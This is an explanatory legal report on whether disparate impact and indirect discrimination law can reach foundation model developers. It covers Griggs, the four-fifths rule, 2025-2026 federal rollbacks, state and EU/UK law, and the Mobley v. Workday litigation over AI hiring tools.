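# Fairness obligations for foundation models with no fixed decision context

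## What does disparate impact law test, and what does a foundation model leave undefined?

Under the American civil rights doctrine of disparate impact, a rule or practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it puts a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, at an unjustified or avoidable disadvantage. Plaintiffs need not show that anybody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about employment tests. Plaintiffs have since used it against landlords and lenders, and in recent years against companies whose software scores people.

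A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks (EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model"). The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these models before anyone knows which decisions they will inform, whom those decisions will be about, or who will choose to use the models. But in a disparate impact case, a court examines a particular practice and its effect on particular people. It is therefore unclear whether a fairness duty can apply to the model itself or only to its later use, and the answer depends largely on what a court needs to know to apply the test.

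The test is clearest in employment law, because in 1991 Congress wrote its steps into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That text is still in force. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has declared the agency's interpretation of the text unconstitutional.

### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination or the explicit use of a protected characteristic in a decision, such as when an employer tells a language model to mark down women. If an employer tells the model only to find good candidates and ends up interviewing few women, the employer may have a disparate impact problem.

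Bains argues in *When Machines Discriminate* that disparate treatment law addresses little of what goes wrong with AI. Few companies deliberately design a system to discriminate, and when a system does treat people differently by race or sex, outsiders can rarely find out because the design is secret or too complex to read. Under disparate impact law, as Bains summarizes it, a neutral system that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it serves a substantial interest and there is no less discriminatory way to design it. The word "design" suggests a test aimed at whoever built the system. But section 703(k) of Title VII concerns a practice that an employer or similar body "uses", and a company can build a model without using it on a single job applicant.

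Correcting a disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. Section 703(l) forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treats a model's score as a score on such a test, an employer who notices that the model ranks Black applicants lower cannot add ten points to each of their scores and has to change the practice for everyone instead.

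### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a generating plant in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly confined Black workers to the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the operating departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees who wanted to work in any other department to pass two professionally prepared tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. The tests were the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

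In North Carolina 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, according to the 1960 census. In another case the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests.

The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without disputing the finding that the company had adopted these requirements with no intent to discriminate. It held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that such a practice is lawful only if the employer can show that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. A vice-president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve its workforce, but nobody had meaningfully studied whether they would, and white employees hired under the older, looser rules were doing their jobs well.

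*Griggs* is relevant to foundation models because it involved a general intelligence test, which is not made for any one job. The Court said the case showed how inadequate "broad and general testing devices" can be. It also relied on EEOC guidelines under which an employer cannot justify a test merely by pointing to the expertise of the people who prepared it. The Court concluded that any test an employer uses must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". But it ruled on Duke Power's use of the Wonderlic test for jobs at that plant, not on the test itself, and an employer elsewhere with good evidence for its own jobs could have gone on using it.

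In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, applies the same question to software. She writes that Title VII predates machine-scored résumés, but that one can still ask whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Answering that question requires knowing what the job is.

### The three steps of a case

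Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for one kind of job, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. It gives a general-purpose language model each résumé and the job advertisement, asks for a score out of 100, and invites the 400 highest-scoring applicants to an interview, 250 from group A and 150 from group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that the employer selects, is 250/500 = 50% for group A and 150/500 = 30% for group B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, here 30%/50% = 0.6.

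A rejected applicant from group B who sues must first demonstrate, under section 703(k), that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. The EEOC describes this as proof, generally through statistical comparisons, of a substantial adverse impact on a protected group; the employer can challenge the statistics or present its own. The plaintiff must also tie the disparity to the right practice. If the employer also reads cover letters, the plaintiff must separate the effect of that reading from the effect of the model's ranking. But if the elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Separating the elements is difficult with a language model because the model, the employer's instructions and the cutoff together produce the ranking.

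If the plaintiff succeeds, the burden moves to the employer, who must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is the business necessity defense, and the evidence for it usually comes from validation, the study of whether scores track performance in the job. It is a heavy burden. By the definitions in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, a party "demonstrates" something only by meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The employer therefore has to bring evidence and also convince the court with it, and if the evidence is evenly balanced the employer loses. (An employer who can prove that the practice did not cause the disparity never has to justify it.)

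If the employer justifies the practice, the burden returns to the plaintiff at the third step. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same legitimate need with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. In the example, the alternative might be a different prompt, a different model or a structured interview. Congress directed courts to interpret this requirement under the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio*. That ruling made disparate impact cases harder to win, and Congress partly overturned it in 1991.

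### The four-fifths rule

People who work on fairness in software often skip these steps and compare the impact ratio with 0.8. That number comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which the EEOC plans to rescind in part, according to the National Law Review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.6, well below that threshold.

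The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that helps agencies decide which employers to examine more closely. It covers only the first step of a case, and it is a poor guide even there, because a ratio ignores the number of people involved. With 500 applicants in each group, the gap of 20 percentage points is about 6.5 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each group has ten applicants and the employer picks five from one and three from the other, the ratio is again 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. The rule can also miss a gap that chance would almost never produce, such as when an employer with 50,000 applicants in each group selects 50% of one and 48% of the other, a ratio of 0.96. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

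Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule, an enforcement aid, into a general "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. They write that in court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and that judges give more weight to significance tests. They also point out that the ratio changes if it is calculated from rejections instead of selections. For example, an employer who accepts 95% of group A and 90% of group B has a selection ratio of about 0.95, well above 0.8, but rejects members of group B twice as often.

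Their other complaint bears more directly on foundation models. Someone has to choose a comparison population before anyone can compute a ratio or run a significance test. For example, a test of whether the fire service disadvantages women who apply to work in Brooklyn could compare its staff with the people of Brooklyn or with those of New York City. Cases have failed because the plaintiff picked too broad a population, and Watkins and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the facts and the statute in each case. A toolkit hides this choice because it treats whatever data set the user loads as the population.

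### From pretraining to a decision

Several companies are usually involved between a foundation model and a rejected applicant. The developer trains and supplies the model. A vendor builds a product for a particular kind of decision, often on another company's foundation model. The deployer is the employer, lender, landlord or agency that uses a model or product to make decisions about people. One company can hold more than one of these roles. The résumé example has no vendor, because the employer queries the developer's model directly.

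The developer trains the model in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions and the developer's rules. A vendor then writes standing instructions for one task, connects the model to a client's records, and decides what the client sees. Finally, the deployer picks the job, sets the cutoff, and decides whether a person looks at the scores before the rejections go out.

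A disparity can enter at any of these points, and the impact ratio of 0.6 does not show which one is responsible. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* collects examples from older systems that match the stages fairly well. Word associations learned from internet text (the raw material of pretraining) put "computer programmer" closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman". Post-training relies partly on human labels, and annotators of hate-speech data disproportionately marked posts in Black vernacular English as offensive. Moderation models trained on those labels did the same. SafeRent, a vendor of tenant scores, failed to account properly for housing vouchers, and this disadvantaged the Black and Hispanic renters who disproportionately hold them. Finally, a deployer can use a tool on people unlike those in its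 training data.

### What the legal test takes as given

All three steps presuppose a decision context, meaning the decision being made, the population it concerns, the outcome it should serve, and the person who makes it. In an ordinary case this context exists before the lawsuit, as Duke Power's plant, jobs and workers did, so nobody remarks on it. A foundation model has no fixed decision context when its developer releases it.

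| Element | Where a court needs it | In the résumé example | What the developer has on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The "particular employment practice" at step one | Interviews for the 400 highest scores | A range of tasks the model can do |
| Population | The selection rates at step one | 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group | Test cases of its own making |
| Legitimate purpose | The "position in question" at step two; the need an alternative must serve at step three | Finding people who will do this job well | No job, and so no measure of doing it well |
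| Decision-maker | The party that uses the practice and can refuse an alternative | The employer | Some customers' names; for freely downloadable models, often not even those |

The gap in the first row is bigger than it looks, because the ratio of selection rates depends on the employer's cutoff as well as on how far apart the model scores the two groups. The developer could measure the difference in scores and still not know the ratio. Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. If a single cutoff selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.6, then group B's curve sits about half a standard deviation lower. If the employer raises the cutoff until only 10% of group A gets through, about 3.5% of group B will, and the ratio falls to 0.35. If it lowers the cutoff until 90% of group A gets through, about 78% of group B will, and the ratio rises to 0.86, which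 satisfies the four-fifths rule. The model, the résumés and the scores are the same in all three cases. Only the cutoff differs, and the employer chooses it without the developer.

The half standard deviation would also change with a different set of applicants. The missing purpose is a more basic problem, because without a specific job there is no performance for a score to predict, and the developer cannot begin the second step. The decision-maker must be one of the respondents Title VII lists, chiefly employers, employment agencies, labor organizations and their agents. The statute does not name model developers, and whether a supplier can count as an agent is a separate dispute.

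Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of its own résumés, and the Leadership Conference reports that the tool learned to penalize women's résumés. Unlike the developer of a foundation model, Amazon knew before training what the tool was for, who would apply, what it wanted from applicants and who would use the scores. A vendor such as SafeRent knows almost as much. It knows that landlords will use its scores to choose tenants, but not which landlords or which applicants.

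A foundation model developer can still write a résumé, change only the name from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans, and check whether the model's score changes. This model-level test is run apart from any real use and requires no applicant pool or cutoff. But it detects something closer to disparate treatment, a response to a signal of race itself. Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed this test, because the company would have rejected an application without a diploma regardless of the name on it.

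### Unknowable, foreseeable and advertised uses

How much of the context is missing also depends on the use, and some uses cannot be known at release. For example, a city might decide two years later to have the model sort requests for emergency housing repairs, using records that did not exist at release. However careful the developer was, it could not have foreseen that purpose or the population affected.

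Résumé ranking, by contrast, is a foreseeable use. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) addressed adverse impact from AI selection tools, and by September 2026 Burrows wrote that many workers apply for jobs through AI screeners. A developer that releases a capable language model now can foresee that employers will use it to rank applicants, some without telling the developer. Terms of use that forbid the practice would, if anything, show that the developer had thought of it. The developer knows the kind of decision and can guess at typical applicants and jobs, which is enough to build a realistic trial, but it does not know which employer will set which cutoff for which job.

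A developer that advertises its model for candidate screening, with a ready-made template and a promise of better hires, has chosen the decision and claimed a purpose for it. It can hardly argue that the model has no particular use, and for screening, its position is about the same as a vendor's. It could be asked what evidence supports the promise, for which jobs, and whether it looked at selection rates in any trial. It still could not have calculated the 0.6 in advance, because that figure also depends on 1,000 people who had not yet applied.

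## Which disparate impact rules are in force at the end of 2026?

In December 2026 a rejected job applicant can still sue an employer for disparate impact, but federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases. Congress writes the statutes, and neither the president nor an agency can amend them. Agencies write regulations, which they normally must publish in draft for comment. They also issue guidance, which they can withdraw with a vote or a signature, and they choose which cases to pursue.

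On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), by the consumer law group NCLC, describes it as ordering agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. The disparate impact rules that remain in each field depend largely on how much of the doctrine was in the statute, or in a Supreme Court interpretation of it, before the order.

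| Statute | Field | Source of the disparate impact rule | Federal rules in early December 2026 | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The statute's text since 1991 | 1978 selection guidelines still in place; EEOC moving to withdraw them | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | 2013 regulation apparently still in place; HUD has proposed deleting it | Yes |
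| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Regulation B and lower courts | Deleted from July 21, 2026 | Unclear |
| Title VI | Programs with federal money | Agency regulations only | Deleted by the Justice Department and several others | No, since 2001 |

### Public programs, credit and housing

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, such as schools, hospitals and transit systems. Its text does not mention unintended effects, but agencies wrote regulations that also prohibit practices with unintended discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. Only the agencies could enforce them, so nobody can once an agency repeals its regulation.

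The Justice Department repealed its ban on policies that "have the effect" of discriminating in December 2025, according to AJJCS's *DOJ Final Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department did so in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) eliminated its provisions on July 24, effective immediately and without notice and comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). If a hospital now uses a language model to decide which patients a nurse calls first, HHS will not investigate unintended racial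 effects under Title VI.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects either, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers them. From 1977 lenders relied on Regulation B, which stated that Congress had intended an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted that test in a final rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) cites the bureau's spring report to Congress, which said that its examiners were already looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead of effects.

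A rejected borrower can still ask a court to hold that the Act covers disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to find the best reading of a statute without deferring to the agency. But some lower-court rulings that favored borrowers drew on the regulation that the bureau has now deleted.

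Home buyers have a second route, because the Fair Housing Act covers the financing of homes as well as their sale and rental. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under that Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already set out the steps of a claim in a 2013 regulation, which HUD (2026) proposed deleting in January 2026. NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for low-income housing, points out that HUD would not replace the regulation and would leave interpretation to the courts. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Its enforcement staff already prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).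 If HUD deletes the regulation, plaintiffs will still be able to bring disparate impact claims, but courts in different parts of the country may divide the burdens of proof differently.

The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Its withdrawal matters particularly for software suppliers because the commission polices unfair practices by most kinds of company, so it did not need to show that a model's developer was an employer, landlord or lender.

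### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

Employment was harder for the administration because Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII. In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether those provisions are constitutional as her agency had interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that under that interpretation they are not.

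The office starts from the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It argues that nearly every job requirement excludes more of one group than of another, so an employer that can be sued over outcomes alone will watch the racial results of its hiring and change its decisions to improve them. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued and won. The office concludes that the government is pressing employers to discriminate by race, which it could not constitutionally order them to do.

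It interprets the statute narrowly enough to avoid the conflict, rather than declaring the statute void. It follows *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Under this interpretation, disparate impact would become a tool to "smoke out" hidden intent. That would greatly change cases about language models, because an employer that buys a model in good faith usually has no hidden motive for a lawsuit to uncover, even if the model's ranking excludes people for no good reason.

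*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this reading because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without disputing the trial court's finding that the company lacked discriminatory intent. The office replies that the finding was controversial, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced its tests, and that there was at least a serious risk that it intended to discriminate. This may be historically accurate, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

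To keep Title VII within the Constitution, the office then tightens each step of a case in the employer's favor.

Under the office's reading, an employer could establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only where a practice has no plausible link to the job. This presumption would favor requirements much like those Duke Power could not defend. It also fits poorly with the 1991 text, which puts the burden of proof on the employer. The office takes much of its lower standard from *Inclusive Communities*, a case under the Fair Housing Act, but Congress never wrote a business necessity test into that act.

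To show causation, the plaintiff would have to identify a specific practice and, from the first complaint onward, give facts showing that this practice caused the disparity, rather than outside conditions or something else the employer does. The office sensibly reasons that an employer cannot justify a practice nobody has identified. But it does not mention section 703(k)'s exception for elements that are not capable of separation, which a plaintiff would most need when challenging a decision made with a model, a prompt and a cutoff.

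The plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative practice has less disparate impact and is equally effective, counting cost and other burdens. If cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgment would prevail. The office cites *Wards Cove* for the point about cost, although the 1991 text ties this step to the law before that decision. The *Wards Cove* passage does quote an earlier opinion, from 1988, but only a plurality of the justices had joined the quoted part.

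Under these rules, the employer in the résumé example would probably win, even with an impact ratio of 0.6. It would argue that machine ranking is a rational way to cut 1,000 applicants to 400. The rejected applicant would have to separate the model's effect from the effects of the prompt and the cutoff, and then propose an equally good alternative. Structured interviews for all 1,000 applicants would fail as an alternative because they would cost more. A different prompt, or another model at the same price, would have a better chance.

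Even adopting that alternative could expose an employer to liability, because the office writes that race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination when the employer's purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer that swaps one model for another because the second selects more Black applicants seems to have that purpose, yet an employer can lose at the third step for refusing the same swap. The office does not explain how an employer could satisfy both demands. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for bias, although the opinion does not declare such testing unlawful.

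### The replies, and whom the opinion binds

On July 1 a group of former EEOC officials, including past chairs, published a rebuttal that called the opinion legally flawed and warned that it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson followed with an essay in the *Texas Law Review Online*. Legal Theory Blog presented the essay in November in *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Kim and Johnson argue that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and invents a conflict with equal protection. They write that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the office has no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

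The three steps support them on proportionality, since an employer can justify even a large disparity. They are also largely right about the evidence. The office relies on predictions about incentives by judges and scholars, and on *Ricci*, in which the employer, New Haven, acted on race and lost. That outcome suggests that Title VII already deterred the behavior the office fears. The office answers in a footnote that New Haven felt the pressure even though it faced no real liability, but one city's decision cannot show how common such pressure is.

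The constitutional question is still open. The Supreme Court declined to decide it in *Ricci*, and in *Inclusive Communities* it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity might raise serious constitutional questions. After *Callais*, a majority of the Court might well accept some of the office's limits.

Until a court agrees with it, the Justice Department's opinion that Title VII disparate impact liability is unconstitutional guides only the executive branch. Kim and Johnson point out that such opinions don't bind anyone else or deserve special weight outside that branch. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) told employers that private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise, as Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) told human resources managers.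 States can also keep enforcing their own disparate impact laws. If the Supreme Court adopted the opinion's reasoning, defendants could use the same argument against those state laws, because the Equal Protection Clause binds the states.

The office also leaves aside age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute, because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. An older applicant who claims that a screening model disadvantages people over 40 can therefore sue without facing the office's constitutional objection.

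Private plaintiffs are still worse off when the EEOC withdraws, because the agency can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins and a rejected applicant may not even know that a model ranked her.

### The EEOC's selection guidelines

The EEOC has moved quickly on documents it could cancel by a vote. At the end of June it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). On October 28 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

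The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies jointly adopted in 1978, have taken longer. They contain the four-fifths rule and detailed instructions for validating tests. The office criticized their validation requirements as going far beyond what Title VII demands, and the Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from federal hiring rules, effective July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) adds that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The same month, in a debate over ending the EEOC's annual workforce reports, Commissioner Kotagal defended demographic data as necessary for disparate impact analysis. Lucas cited the June opinion in response and said she expected a future proposal to address those issues, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

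Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposed rescission of the guidelines to the White House for review in October. The agency's agenda had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. No report of a published rescission had appeared by early December. If the EEOC does withdraw the guidelines, employers will lose a rule of thumb and a manual for validation, but the three steps in section 703(k) will remain.

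### State law

On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published joint guidance in response to the federal changes. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, or use orders and memoranda to change protections under state law. According to NFHA (2026), a national fair housing group, the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care. It creates no new duties, but companies can learn from it what these 14 offices intend to enforce.

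The attorneys general call the justification for a disparate effect "context-specific" and give the needs of a particular business or profession as an example. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that an aptitude test is job-related. Under the attorneys general's approach, someone has to connect the test to a job, which a foundation model's developer cannot do before it knows the job.

State laws differ in how far they go. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local government bodies over methods that have a discriminatory effect, which restored much of the right to sue that *Sandoval* had taken away. California's housing law covers discriminatory effects regardless of intent, but a business can defend a practice by showing that it is necessary to its operation. In Minnesota, an employee can answer an employer's justification by pointing to a "comparably effective"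 practice, a looser standard than the equal effectiveness the Office of Legal Counsel wants. New York wrote disparate impact expressly into its Human Rights Law in December 2025. New Jersey, which is not among the 14, adopted detailed disparate impact regulations the same month. Some states have also passed statutes on AI in hiring and other decisions.

A company that sells or uses one screening product nationwide therefore has reason to keep checking its effects. No federal agency will investigate the product's rankings, but they could lead to a state investigation in Chicago or a private suit anywhere in the country.

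### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law uses the term indirect discrimination for much the same problem. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, though some cover only employment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 permits such a practice if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

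In Europe, the American third step is not separate. The availability of a less discriminatory method is part of the justification, which the employer must prove instead of the plaintiff. If the résumé example took place in Manchester, the employer would have to explain why it needed this model and this cutoff when a structured interview might have excluded fewer people from group B. It could not rely on saving money alone, because British and EU courts do not accept that as a sufficient aim.

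Proportionality also requires a court to weigh the harm against the aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters six or seven meters up in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, but much lower elsewhere. The court accepted that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to check whether less restrictive methods were available and, even if none were, whether the disadvantage to the residents was out of proportion to the benefit. Under Title VII, an American court does not do this final weighing if an employer proves business necessity.

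In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants had to show that a test put their group at a disadvantage, but did not have to explain why. The case concerned a general skills test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew the reason. An applicant could use the same reasoning to challenge a language model's ranking, even if nobody can fully explain how the model produced it. The employer could still justify the test or the ranking.

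The European definition covers a practice that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant can argue from likely as well as actual effects, without waiting for an employer to produce a full set of selection rates. A realistic trial of a model might help prove such a claim. But a developer that has only released a general-purpose model has not supplied two things still needed under the British Act: a person who applies the practice to the claimant, or would apply it, and an aim for the court to weigh.

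## Can a supplier be liable for a decision its customer makes?

When a rejected applicant sues the supplier of the screening software, the supplier can argue that its customer made the decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, is the leading American test of that argument. Workday sells human resources software, including features that compare applicants with job postings. No court has decided whether its tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern whether the statutes cover Workday, who may join the suit, and who must hand over which evidence. A foundation model's developer would face the same disputes, but it would be further removed from the decision.

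### The agency theory

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. He was also rejected for a position at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), and at that stage she had to accept them as true.

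Mobley's first complaint had failed in January 2024. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), it had several gaps, including that it did not specify whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. Much of the later argument has been about which of these the tools applied.

Mobley's second complaint argued that Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination statutes covered Workday as an employment agency, an agent of employers, or an indirect employer. Judge Lin rejected the employment-agency theory in July 2024. All three statutes define an employment agency as one that procures workers for employers, and Title VII and the disability statute also include one that procures jobs for workers. Mobley had found the openings himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and Workday became involved only after he applied.

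Judge Lin accepted the agency theory. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and she held that a third party can be liable as an employer if an employer has delegated to it a job that employers traditionally do, such as deciding which applicants to reject and which to interview. Workday argued that the phrase makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. She ruled that this argument came too late and was wrong in any case.

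To show why, she imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor is liable as their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The example is weaker for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for a tool's effects without knowing how it works. There, the argument for suing the vendor is mostly practical, since one vendor's tool can affect applicants at thousands of employers and the vendor can change it for all of them.

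It also didn't matter to Judge Lin that software did the screening. She cited an older case in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that favored men. She wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

The judge limited which suppliers count as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and excludes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections. But Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

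The disparate impact claims therefore went ahead. Workday objected that Mobley had not identified one particular practice, because its tools vary with each customer's preferences. Judge Lin answered that the tools could plausibly share a "common component", since so many employers in so many industries had rejected Mobley. A foundation model that many vendors build on is a common component of this kind. Mobley still has to prove that Workday's tools have a common component and that it causes a disparity.

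The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because awareness of a disparity does not amount to intent. She also dismissed his claim under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act that Workday had aided and abetted its customers. That claim required him to show that an employer discriminated against him, that Workday knew the employer's conduct was unlawful, and that Workday gave the employer substantial help, but he had not accused any particular employer of discriminating. She did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer, meaning an outsider with unusual control over a worker's relationship with the actual employer.

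Judge Lin's reading of "agent" is one trial judge's ruling at an early stage of the case, and an appeals court could disagree. Ordinarily an agent agrees to act on someone's behalf and subject to that person's control. Judge Lin treated the customers' lack of tight control over Workday's tools as a reason to let applicants sue Workday separately. A court that required the ordinary elements of agency might count that lack of control in Workday's favor.

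### The age collective and California law

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". She limited that phrase to cases where Workday's own AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the result was something other than a recommendation to hire. It must also be true that either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

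The definition excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer alone selected, even if Workday's software did the screening. She wrote that Workday would then be no different from the spreadsheet.

She also held that differences between employers did not prevent a collective at this stage, because the plaintiffs could use statistics to prove the net effect of one recommendation system across all the employers. A supplier like Workday has no applicants of its own for these jobs, but a court could partly fill that gap by treating everyone its AI scored as the group to study. In July 2025 she extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, and told Workday to propose a timetable for identifying the customers that had switched them on, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

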